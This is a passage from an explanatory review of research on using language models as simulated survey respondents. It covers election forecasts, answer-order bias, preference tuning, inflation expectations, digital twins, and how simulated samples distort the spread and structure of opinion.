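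The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o mini was more accurate for some groups. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of people giving each answer whom the model correctly identifies, was 3.4 points higher for people aged 45 to 59 than for those aged 18 to 29. They found no clear difference between men and women or between urban and rural residents, and they did not compare people by education or class. The age difference is small and may have the same cause as the scores on trust. If middle-aged Chileans agree with one another more, a model that gives the majority answer will match more of them.

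### Elections with many parties

Votes in a multi-party system are harder to predict than American votes because there are more options and party loyalty has less influence on how people vote. Some people also vote tactically where a party needs a minimum share of the vote to enter parliament. Von der Heyde and colleagues built personas from respondents to a German study of the 2017 election, including their party attachments and their views on issues such as immigration. GPT-3.5 predicted each person's vote and overestimated support for the Greens and the Left party. It captured the tendencies of typical voters, such as committed partisans, but missed the mixed motives of many others. The leftward error resembles the liberal default that Santurkar's team measured in American tests.

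*United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), a later study by members of the same team, covered all 27 European Union countries. GPT-4 Turbo answered as 26,047 people from a 2023 survey to predict their votes in the 2024 European Parliament elections, before the results existed. It predicted average turnout of 83%, but the actual figure was 49%. It picked the winning party in 11 countries, and its errors on party shares averaged 7 to 15 points. Predictions were least accurate in Eastern European countries with Slavic languages, and they were less accurate everywhere when personas contained only demographic traits. Part of the turnout error may come from the prompt, which asked for either "No" or the name of one party and so would tend to count people who were only likely to vote as certain voters.

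A Czech study appears to contradict this. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models profiles of 3,880 Czechs, written in Czech, and asked for the probability that each person voted and the probability that they chose each party. For the 2021 parliamentary election, the best models had an average error of about 2.5 points per party, which is in the range of the errors in the last polls before the vote. Asking for probabilities also avoids the European study's problem with turnout.

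But the models' training text ran to 2023 or 2024, long after the election. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, its average error was 0.5 points, smaller than when it simulated thousands of Czechs. The model had already learned the outcome from its training text. Neruda and colleagues accept this, and argue that the simulation is valuable for its detail. For example, the simulated votes for the two main opposition coalitions rose and fell together across profiles, as they do across real municipalities. However, the overall result can't show that the method would work for an election that isn't in the training text, and it didn't work in the European test.

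Vote choice may be easier to simulate than opinions on issues. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT models were much less accurate on issues, in tests that included American and Chinese opinion data.

### What a country's name contributes

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) examined where the information in a simulated national sample comes from. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions as 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. The figures below are for Qwen.

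Across all 1,260 combinations of country and question, the correlation between simulated and real averages was 0.82. This is high mostly because the questions use different answer scales. Answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have higher averages than answers on a scale from 1 to 4 in every country, so a model can get a high correlation just by using the right scale for each question. When Wang compared the 30 countries on each question separately, the median correlation was only 0.44.

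On 11 questions the model ranked the countries backwards. The most negative correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The prompt gave the scale only as numbers, and on most of these questions a low number meant agreement. Labeling the two ends of the scale in words largely removed the reversal.

Wang then varied the personas. With only age and gender, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The name alone did just as well, and the full profile of 20 traits did worse. Within countries, the correlation between simulated answers and those of the people they stood for was only about 0.03, while a simple statistical model with five demographic traits reached 0.21. The 685 simulated answers for each country were in effect one guess repeated with random variation, and they varied only about 60% as much as real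 answers.

The strongest evidence against the simulated samples is Wang's comparison with a method that uses no language model. The method estimates a country's average answer by averaging those of the other countries in its region. It ranked countries about as well as the best prompt did, and its estimates were closer to the real values than those from the full profiles on 41 of the 42 questions. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, its typical error was 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the model.

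Larger models might do better than these two. Training on international survey answers also helps, though less on questions outside the training data. Neighbouring countries do not always have the surveys needed to calculate a regional average. Where those surveys are missing, Wang would still accept a model's rough ranking of countries if the model has already matched real surveys on the same topic elsewhere.

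## Experiments that vary the prompt or the training

Wang's test of national samples changed one part of the persona at a time, which showed where the model's information came from. Other researchers have varied the prompt or the model's training in the same way. They keep the survey question and the population fixed, change one thing, and check whether the estimate moves closer to real answers. A comparison with a poll shows how large an error is, and an experiment that changes only one thing can also show what causes it.

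### Twenty simulated answers or one direct estimate

Gong and colleagues compared two ways of prompting GPT-4o mini. Its direct estimates were more accurate than its twenty role-played answers in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The 20 groups combined five categories of ideology with two of gender and two of race. The comparison poll, the Cooperative Election Study, has about 3,000 respondents per group on average, so sampling error explains little of the difference between the methods.

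The average normalised Wasserstein distance from the real answers was about 0.09 for the direct estimates and about 0.20 for the simulated answers. The direct estimates were also closer to the group's average opinion in 72.7% of cases, and their error in that average was smaller by about a tenth of the answer scale.

The errors in standard deviation (0.42 too low for the simulated answers and 0.04 too high for the direct estimates) are almost certainly in steps of the original answer scale. Gong and colleagues rescaled the average answers to run from 0 to 1, but their appendix doesn't mention rescaling the standard deviations. In one case the direct estimate's standard deviation exceeded the human one by 0.591, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, where a standard deviation can't be above 0.5. On a four-point question where real answers have a standard deviation of about 1, an error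 of 0.42 would make the simulated answers about two-fifths less spread out than the real ones.

Some of the simulated sample's disadvantage comes from its small size. If 60% of a group supports a policy, twenty answers drawn at random from the group would miss that figure by about 9 points on average. But chance can't explain the many sets of twenty identical answers, because random draws from a group split 60/40 would produce such a set only about once in 27,000 attempts.

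The errors of the direct estimates were also easier to predict. Gong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted these errors using only the question's wording, the group and the form of the prompt. On questions it had not seen, it explained 53% of the variation in the distance from real opinion and 69% of the variation in the error in spread. For the simulated answers, the same kind of model did worse than guessing the average error. A pollster could use such predictions to decide which questions still need real respondents, but only after checking the language model against real answers to many similar questions.

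Ideology mattered most among the group traits. The distance was 0.016 larger for very conservative groups than for moderates, or nearly a fifth of the average distance. This fits Pew's finding of larger errors for Republicans. Differences by race and gender were too small to distinguish from chance. The race result provides little evidence about Pew's errors for Black adults, because Gong and colleagues put all non-white Americans in one category.

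The study used a single small model that is now old, but this doesn't necessarily bias the comparison towards direct estimation, since Verasight found that the same model simulated respondents better than the later o3 and GPT-5 did. Training-data leakage is a bigger problem because it would favour the direct estimate. A model that had read the published percentages could repeat them when asked for percentages, but might not use them when playing one person. The personas also didn't vary age, education and region, as a typical simulated sample does, which would have added some of the missing variety.

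### False consensus and false division

We would expect twenty identical answers from a model that always gives a persona's most likely answer. As the example about Pew's twins showed, answering this way makes a group with 60% support unanimously in favor and a group with 40% support unanimously opposed, which turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap.

A single mechanism thus makes members of the same group seem to agree more, and the groups seem to differ more, than they really do. With two groups of equal size, group membership explains 4% of the variation in the real answers but 100% in the simulated ones.

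But the mechanism widens the gap between the groups only when they fall on opposite sides of 50%, and eliminates it when they fall on the same side.

| Real support in two equal groups | Simulated support | Real gap | Simulated gap | Real topline | Simulated topline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 100% and 0% | 20 points | 100 points | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 30 points | 0 points | 75% | 100% |
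| 45% and 10% | 0% and 0% | 35 points | 0 points | 27.5% | 0% |

This helps explain why some studies find exaggerated groups and others find groups that look too similar. Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, in *AI as Respondent*, gave five models the same descriptions of families that 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States had rated in surveys on family ideals. The models' answers varied too little overall and differed too little between groups. This can happen on a rating scale whenever two groups have the same typical answer. If most people in each group would give a family 7 out of 10, but one group has more dissenters who would give it 3, a model that always answers 7 leaves out the dissenters and so shows no difference between the groups.

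Few models always give the most likely answer, and users can partly control how strongly a model favors it. A setting called temperature determines how the model chooses its next token. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, at 1 it draws according to its own probabilities, and above 1 it chooses unlikely tokens more often than it would at 1.

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but it flattens the distribution of answers to every question, whether or not people are divided on it. Suppose a model gives 90/10 both for a question on which people split 60/40 and for one on which they do split 90/10. Any temperature that corrects the first estimate makes the second one wrong.

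### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Meister and colleagues measured how much accuracy five models lost when they wrote out thirty answers instead of stating percentages. The error grew by 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Claude Opus.

Opus was the most accurate of the five models at stating distributions, with an average total variation distance of 0.226. Its runs of thirty answers scored 0.325, not much better than the 0.363 of an equal split. A model can therefore be good at stating how a group divides but mediocre at reproducing that division in its answers. Even a perfect sampler would have some error over thirty draws, but that applies equally to all five models, so it can't explain why Opus lost so much more accuracy than the others.

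The runs of thirty answers still did much better than raw token probabilities. When a model writes thirty answers in a row, it can balance each new answer against the earlier ones. It can't do this across separate requests because each one starts without the earlier answers, so a less likely answer is no more probable on the fourth attempt than on the first.

For researchers who need simulated individual respondents, Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and then drawing answers from them with an ordinary random number generator. This ensures that the answers vary as much as the model's percentages imply, but the percentages may still be wrong. If a researcher draws each question separately, a simulated person's answer on taxes will also be unrelated to their answer on welfare.

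The study also varied the information about the group in the prompt. One version only named the group, while another also included the group's real answers to the five most similar questions in the dataset. Adding these answers improved the estimates of every model except GPT-3.5.

Giving the models real answers as examples helped most clearly on a question with no obvious political content. Meister's team asked people how likely they were to read each of 235 books, and asked the models to predict the ratings of Democrats and Republicans. When told only to answer as Democrats, the models predicted on average that 13% of ratings would be "very unlikely" and 25% "very likely". The real figures were 33% and 12%. The models had apparently applied a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. The error fell considerably when they were given real answers about other books.

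### The letter in front of the answer

Another problem with token probabilities is that researchers usually read them from the letters that label the options. If a model gives the letter A a higher probability regardless of which answer it labels, the result depends on which answer is listed first.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models for bias toward particular answer letters. They gave the models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's annual survey of matters such as employment, education and health insurance, and varied the order of the answers. On a yes/no question, an unbiased model would choose A half the time on average across both orders. All the models departed substantially from this, and the smaller ones sometimes chose A almost regardless of the question.

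With the options in their original order, the spread of a model's answers barely depended on the question. Americans split almost evenly between male and female, while nearly all of those asked whether they have given birth in the past year answer no. But a given model's probabilities were about equally spread on both questions.

Averaging over the orders of the answer options removes the preference for a letter. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on A, whichever answer that is. It gives yes 90% when yes comes first and 10% when yes comes second, so the average is 50%. If the content also affects its answers, the figures might be 90% and 40%, and the average of 65% shows a real leaning towards yes.

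After this correction, the averaged answers of base models, which have learned only to predict text, were close to an equal split on every question. Models with further training varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an equal split than to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was nearer to it than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

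This affects the interpretation of studies of whose opinions a model shares. A model that answers 50/50 to every question will be 5 points from a group that splits 55/45 and 30 points from a group that splits 80/20. It will therefore seem to represent the more evenly divided group better, although its answers contain no information about either group.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in opinion questions, using data from Santurkar's American study and Anthropic's international one. The groups that Santurkar's team had found closest to the base models, such as moderates and people on low incomes, gave the most evenly split answers. People over 65, who had seemed poorly represented, gave the least evenly split answers of any age group.

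The same artefact may account for part of the shift towards liberal and well-educated opinion that Santurkar's team saw in models trained on human ratings, but probably not all of it. Three of the largest tuned models didn't fit the pattern when the options stayed in their original order. A preference for the letter A can't have caused the errors in favour of left-wing parties in the German election test, which came from written predictions about individual people, or the larger errors for conservatives in the Gong study, which came from stated percentages.

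The prompts in this experiment named no population, so the results show a model's default answers rather than its ability to imitate a particular group. The preference for certain options has persisted since then. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the evidence and reports that researchers agree on the size of the effect but not on its direction, which differs between models. Telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't eliminate the effect, and neither does asking it to reason first. Statistical corrections need token probabilities, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models. If a model returns only text, the remaining remedy is to shuffle the options and average the results.

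### Context, examples and reasoning

Direct estimation avoids the letters, but the model still needs information about whose opinion it is estimating. *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2026) is a benchmark of polls that users posted on Reddit and on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Its 3,918 polls consist of 1,959 originals and a machine translation of each. Fifteen models predicted the percentages for each poll. Most prompts described the platform's users and gave some background on the topic. For a Reddit poll on whether AI threatens people's jobs, for example, the prompt described Reddit's users as 58% American and generally interested in technology.

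Removing this context lowered every model's score, by 5.9% on average. The loss was about 4% for the best models and more than 7% for some of the weakest. Leaving out only the description of the platform lowered scores slightly more than leaving out only the background on the topic. Similarly, in Wang's European experiment, the country's name accounted for most of the persona's effect.

Most of the leading models did better on the platform from their own part of the world, with Western models doing better on Reddit and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on Weibo. Every poll existed in both languages, so Mao and colleagues could separate the effect of language from that of the population. Changing the platform made a large difference, but translating the poll made little.

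OpenAI's o3 had the highest score of any model tested, 0.892 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Predicting an equal split among the options scored 0.701, and a random subsample of the real votes scored 0.972. But o3 picked the most popular option in only 58% of the polls, compared with 31% by chance.

These polls have no defined population, because anyone who saw one could vote. The benchmark includes any poll with more than 100 votes. A good score therefore shows that a model can predict what the users of a website will click. Some polls date from 2019 and were public long before the models' training ended.

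Mao and colleagues also report that context helped more than examples did. Examples did improve results in the Meister study, but those were real answers from the group in question. The MindVote prompts instead used another model's predictions and reasoning, which contain no new information about how people voted. The two results are compatible if examples help by providing data rather than by showing the model what a good answer looks like.

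Asking a model to think harder has had little effect. In the Gong study, asking for a one-sentence justification reduced the distance of direct estimates by 0.003, from an average of 0.09. Reminding the model that the distribution does not have to be symmetrical made the estimated average opinion slightly less accurate.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found much the same on a larger scale. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, which include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. It scores a model by how much of the distance between an equal split and the real distribution it closes:

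Score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / equal split's distance)

Both distances are total variation distances, and the second is an average over the dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with 40.8, but scored 39.5 when it reasoned at length before answering. More reasoning raised o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0, and step-by-step instructions lowered GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning is a poor match for people who answer quickly and by rule of thumb. It's also possible that these models already used the information they had about the population, and that more reasoning couldn't supply what was missing.

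Across eight models, the SimBench score correlated much more strongly with a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects (0.94) than with a mathematics competition (0.48). Eight is a small number of models, and they differ in many ways at once. But the result makes sense for direct estimates, which depend on what a model has learned about people. In Verasight's simulated samples, by contrast, the stronger models did worse.

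### What preference tuning does to a 60/40 split

Before releasing a base model as a chatbot, companies train it to follow instructions and usually also to produce answers that people rate highly. The second step is called preference tuning. In the standard version, human raters compare answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings as a numerical reward, and the language model learns to produce answers that get a high reward. The training also penalizes the model for moving too far from the base model, and the number β sets the weight of that penalty.

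The best solution to this trade-off has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that one then rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a base model gives yes a probability of 60% and no 40%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If the reward for yes is higher by β, the odds grow by a factor of e (about 2.72) and become 4.08 to 1, or about 80% yes and 20% no. Because the reward difference is in an exponent, a small preference among the raters can have a large effect when β is small.

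| Reward advantage of "yes" | New split |
|---|---|
| None | 60/40 |
| ½ β | 71/29 |
| 1 β | 80/20 |
| 2 β | 92/8 |
| 3 β | 97/3 |

If raters slightly prefer one answer each time, that is enough to push a model toward always giving the most likely answer, because nothing in the procedure rewards it for saying no to 40% of the people who ask. This can happen even if raters don't dislike disagreement.

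The effect on group gaps depends on which answer earns the reward. A base model might put support for a policy at 60% in one group and 40% in another group of the same size. If raters favour whatever sounds typical of the persona, and each group's majority answer therefore earns one β more reward than the alternative, the estimates move to 80% and 20%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 60. If raters instead give that extra reward to the same answer for both groups, for instance because it sounds more tolerant, the estimates move to 80% and 64%. The gap shrinks to 16 points, and estimated overall support rises from 50% to 72%.

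Preference tuning can therefore exaggerate the differences between groups or push every group towards the same opinion, which is one more reason why simulated gaps are sometimes too wide and sometimes too narrow. When the favoured answer is the less common one, a reward advantage of one β reverses the majority, from 60/40 to 36/64.

Real training only approximates the formula, and raters usually judge whole replies rather than single survey answers. The formula may also explain why tuning harms direct estimates less than role-play. When a model states percentages, it chooses a list such as "60% yes, 40% no". Tuning may make the model more likely to write that particular list, but the list can still describe a divided public.

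### Base and tuned models compared

SimBench tests these effects in 13 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by how much people disagreed and compared the scores within each pair. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly split.

Tuning helped by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement increased, with a correlation of −0.94 across the bins of questions. It reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76/24 on a yes/no question. On more divided questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

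Hu and colleagues explain this by the goals of the two kinds of training. Pretraining heavily penalizes a base model for giving a low probability to something people write, so the model learns to cover the full range of what they say. Preference tuning rewards a model for concentrating on one highly rated answer, even if other answers are common. In a statistical breakdown of the effect, the tuned models lost 1.7 points because their estimates were less spread out, but gained 6.5 points in other ways, probably because they followed the instructions better.

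However, the experiment varied both the training and the method of getting estimates. Hu and colleagues read the base models' estimates from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. This was reasonable because stated percentages worked much better for tuned models, and base models are not trained to follow such a request. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the method.

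Base models may also do well on divided questions simply because they spread their answers evenly. The base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested gave nearly even answers to every question once the order of the options no longer mattered. Such a model does well when people are evenly split and badly when they agree, even if it has no information about public opinion. This alone would produce a sloping line like the one in SimBench. The best base model scored only 15.9, where an equal split scores about 0, so even this model captured little beyond an equal split.

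The evidence for the benefit on questions with wide agreement is stronger, because an estimate spread evenly across the options can't be accurate when most people choose the same one. The harm on divided questions is plausible and fits the theory, but establishing it would require a comparison that gets estimates from both versions of a model by the same method.

Another SimBench result fits the idea that raters' preferences shift models' answers as well as making them less varied. Even the best models often did worse than an equal split across the answer options on questions about manipulative attitudes and belief in conspiracies. Companies train their models not to express such views, and a model that gives them too little probability will underestimate how many people hold them. However, GPT-4.1 did very well on one test of authoritarian attitudes.

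The five leading models also scored lower when asked about a particular group instead of the whole population. Their scores fell by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political groups and 9.9 for groups defined by how religious they were. The benchmark's questions were chosen because groups differ most on them, so the drops would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

### An accurate median with almost no disagreement

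Research on inflation expectations shows that an accurate average can completely hide a lack of variety in a model's answers. Economists regularly ask households how much they expect prices to rise. Households' answers vary widely, which matters because people who expect high inflation may spend, save and bargain over wages differently.

*Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, a working paper by Ami Dalloul of the University of Duisburg-Essen and a co-author, compares models with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations. The co-author describes the results in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026). The survey's median expectation in 2020 was about 3%, and Meta's Llama 3 produced about the same median when prompted to answer as a matching set of households. But 95% of the simulated answers fell within a range of two percentage points,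 while real answers ranged from about −25% to 27%.

Other models did no better. The researchers tested five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against two surveys of households and one of professional forecasters. Between 44% and 70% of the real respondents gave an answer more than 3 points away from the most common one, but almost none of the simulated respondents did. Adding detail to the personas and telling the models not to look up statistics did not make the answers more varied.

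Dalloul and the co-author attribute the agreement among personas to memory rather than preference tuning. Official inflation figures and the published results of these surveys appear throughout the models' training text. If every persona starts from the same remembered figure, thousands of them will give similar answers close to the published median. In that case, the accurate median is a sign of training-data leakage rather than successful simulation.

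Models don't reliably follow instructions to disregard information from after a given date. *Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) asked models to forecast inflation and house prices as if from an earlier date. Despite strict instructions, the models sometimes mentioned later events, and those that reason before answering did so extensively.

A prompt can also supply the average directly. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-3.5 answer the Bank of England's household survey during the 2022 surge in prices. The prompts included recent inflation rates for food, energy and other goods, and the model tracked the survey's overall results over short horizons. Including these rates is a reasonable way to imitate what households know, but it means the model needs little information about how households differ to match the average.

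To test the role of memory, Dalloul and a co-author trained a small version of Llama 3 to do badly at reproducing official inflation figures and published survey averages, while using material from individual-level surveys to preserve its other abilities. Before this training, 92% of the model's answers exactly matched the most common answer and none was more than 3 points away from it. Afterwards, 24% matched it and 43% were more than 3 points away, compared with 44% in the real survey.

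The result supports the explanation based on memory, but the survey material used in the same training could also have widened the range of answers. Disrupting a model's knowledge of inflation might also make its answers more varied without making them more like people's answers.

The researchers therefore checked whether the altered model would respond to information as people do. In an earlier experiment, American households had stated their expectations before and after reading a fact such as the central bank's inflation target. The original Llama 3 responded in the same way whatever information it was given. The altered model's answers fell when it was given information about monetary policy, as the households' answers had. This was true at least in the largest cluster of simulated respondents, which made up 80% of the sample. A version altered by a different method of forgetting showed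 no such effect, although its answers to the original survey had spread out almost as much.

The more successful version matched the overall level and spread of the human answers fairly well but got the differences between groups wrong. It gave the highest expectations to people with a college education, contrary to the pattern among real households.

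## Digital twins and the structure of people's beliefs

Pew's twins were inaccurate despite their long profiles. Other researchers have compared each twin with the person it simulates, which tests more directly whether extra information about each person helps.

### Building and testing a twin

Researchers collect many answers from each participant through questionnaires or interviews. They put these answers into the model's prompt, word for word or as a summary, and add a question whose answer they have held back. The model answers as that person, and the researchers compare its answer with the participant's own.

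Researchers can score digital twins by accuracy, which is how close each twin's answer is to its own person's, or by correlation. For a given question, the correlation is high if the people who give high answers have twins that also give high answers. Neither score measures the opinion distribution. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each one point off, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5. The second pair gets the order of the two people right, which improves the correlation, but its average is 4, while the people's average is 3.

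In an early test, Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). They then gave the transcripts to a language model and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American attitudes. The first version of the paper reported an encouraging accuracy of 85%.

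The 85% is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants gave the same answers again two weeks later. Park's team made this adjustment because people don't always repeat their own answers. A revision from November 2026 gives the figures before this division. Twins with interviews matched 69.4% of people's answers, and people matched 79.5% of their own, a ratio of 87%. But twins with only demographic traits matched 60.4%, which already gives a ratio of 76%. The interviews closed about half of the gap between the demographic twins and people's own consistency. Twins with both interviews and survey answers matched 72.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap.

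A relative score can exceed 100%. If someone has an 80% chance of saying yes each time they hear a question, two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always says yes will match them 80% of the time, for a relative score of 118%. Twins therefore score higher by always giving a person's most likely answer, which also makes simulated samples too uniform.

### The "Funhouse Mirrors" study

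Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The paper has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to AAAS's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. Each twin's profile held one American's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, whose outcomes they had registered in advance. The 1,784 people who took part and their twins answered the same questions, which covered 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

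The average correlation between the full twins and people was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for twins with only demographic traits. Accuracy barely differed. On a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, the full twins scored 0.748, the demographic twins 0.746, and a model with no personal information 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

The twins also reproduced the distribution of people's answers poorly. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

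Peng and colleagues group the errors into five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins stay too close to the model's default answers.
- **Stereotyping.** On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers were on average 0.13 from those of the demographic twins, but 0.25 from those of the people they represented.
- **Representation bias.** Twins are less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or less moderate political views.
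- **Ideological bias.** Twins trust other people more than real respondents do, and are more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins tend to answer factual questions perfectly and make fewer of the usual errors of judgement.

Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The highest correlation from any setup was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. Replacing the full profile of about 128,000 characters with a summary a tenth as long made little difference.

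Much of the limit seems to lie in the profiles. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on the same profiles and up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and other people's answers still stayed below 0.29. Five hundred answers about someone's personality and habits apparently contain little information about how that person will answer an unfamiliar question. Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that more detail can't fully solve this, because people's behavior changes with the situation while a fixed profile stays the same. Their proof depends on two assumptions about how people and simulations behave.

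### Why the best guess about each person gives the wrong distribution

As the Chilean example showed, predicting individuals well can conflict with reproducing the distribution. The conflict gets worse as the profiles reveal less. Let ρ be the correlation between people's answers and the best possible prediction from their profiles. If every twin gives that prediction, the twins' standard deviation is only ρ times the human one, because the twins lack the differences that the profiles can't explain. Drawing each twin's answer at random around the prediction can restore the full spread, but it lowers the twins' correlation with the real people to ρ².

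| Best possible correlation (ρ) | Spread if twins give the best guess | Spread if twins draw at random | Correlation if twins draw at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% of human spread | 100% | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 0.81 |

A simulated sample can therefore have the right distribution even if its correlation with the individuals behind it is low. With profiles as uninformative as those in the first row, a sample with a perfect distribution would have a correlation of only 0.09. The narrow spread and wrong averages of Peng's twins are stronger evidence against using them to estimate opinion.

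*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that synthetic answers approximated the average answer of people with a given profile but matched individuals' answers only weakly, a pattern close to the best-guess case.

### Better results from Germany and the Netherlands

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much higher scores with the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed households since 1984. They gave three open models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and tested the twins on 183 other questions. Google's Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, with a correlation of 0.502. Alibaba's Qwen 3 had an accuracy of 76.7% and the best correlation, 0.590, which is three times the correlation in Peng's study. The spread of answers was close to the human level for two of the three models, and about 12% narrower than the human spread for Gemma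 4.

Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German data contain more information about what makes each person different, but the questions were probably also easier. With only basic background facts, their twins had correlations between 0.25 and 0.36, higher than Peng's twins achieved with full profiles. Only about 7 of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about topics such as work, housing, income and migration, where one fact about a person often implies another. The profile and test questions also covered the same topics because they came from a single survey, split at random, whereas Peng's participants answered questions from entirely new studies.

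The German result is thus good evidence that a model can fill in missing facts about someone's circumstances, and much weaker evidence about opinions.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a wider mix of questions on a Dutch panel recruited by probability sampling. They built twins from people's answers from before 2023 and compared the twins' answers with those the same people gave from 2023 onwards. In the main test, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers in full.

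The distributions improved far more than the individual predictions. Jia and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-5.4's average divergence fell from 0.530 to 0.375 with background facts such as age, income and household type, and to 0.306 with the fullest profile, which added a long survey history. The background facts therefore accounted for about 70% of the improvement. The baseline was easy to improve on because the model was asked the same question 500 times with nothing to distinguish one respondent from the next.

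The table shows the improvement in accuracy from extra data in each study. The German figures are for one setup of Qwen 3, the only one the researchers also tested without personal information.

| Study | No personal data | Background facts only | Fullest profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park (US attitudes) | – | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Peng (new US studies) | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann (German panel) | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% |
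| Jia (Dutch panel) | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |

Accuracy levels aren't comparable between rows because the studies scored answers differently. Jia's team counted only exact matches, while Peng's team and the German team gave partial credit for near misses on a scale. This is why Peng's twins score higher than Jia's, even though the extra data added almost nothing to the accuracy of Peng's twins. The gain from left to right within each row is more informative, and it is largest where the profile covers the same topics as the test.

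Correlations also depend on how they are calculated. Peng and colleagues note that Park's first paper reported much higher correlations than theirs because it calculated them across questions for each person. Such correlations can be high because nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others, as in Wang's European study.

For public opinion, the Dutch study is the most useful of the four because it measures distributions directly and covers political attitudes. The twins' distributions were closest to people's on religion, family, and politics and values, and furthest on personality, leisure and social life. The twins were most accurate on questions with few answer options and broad agreement. Accuracy was similar for men and women and across age groups. Jia's team did not compare groups by education, income or ideology, so this result doesn't contradict Peng's findings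 about those groups.

### Which opinions go together

A language model can estimate every percentage correctly and still misrepresent how people's opinions are related. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and 70% of one party and 30% of the other support a carbon tax. The same percentages support stricter gun laws, so overall support for each policy is 50%. Suppose also that, within each party, people who support one policy are no more likely than others to support the other. A model could get all these percentages right but simulate people whose answers to the two questions match more often than real people's do.

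| | Support both | Carbon tax only | Gun laws only | Support neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 21% | 21% | 29% | 0.16 |
| Model | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.80 |

In this country, 42% of people support one policy and oppose the other, but the model estimates 10%. A politician who relied on the model would overestimate support for a bill that combines the two policies, and would miss many voters a single issue might win over.

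*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey and found this kind of error in all of them. The models were given demographic personas and 52 questions about attitudes. One measure was the share of the variation in answers that lies along a single dimension, such as left to right. In the two-question example, this share is (1 + correlation) / 2, or 58% for the people and 90% for the model. Simulated answers to different questions were substantially more strongly related than real ones, and the personas' demographic traits accounted for much more of that relationship. The models also exaggerated the main dimension of disagreement and missed weaker patterns that cut across it.

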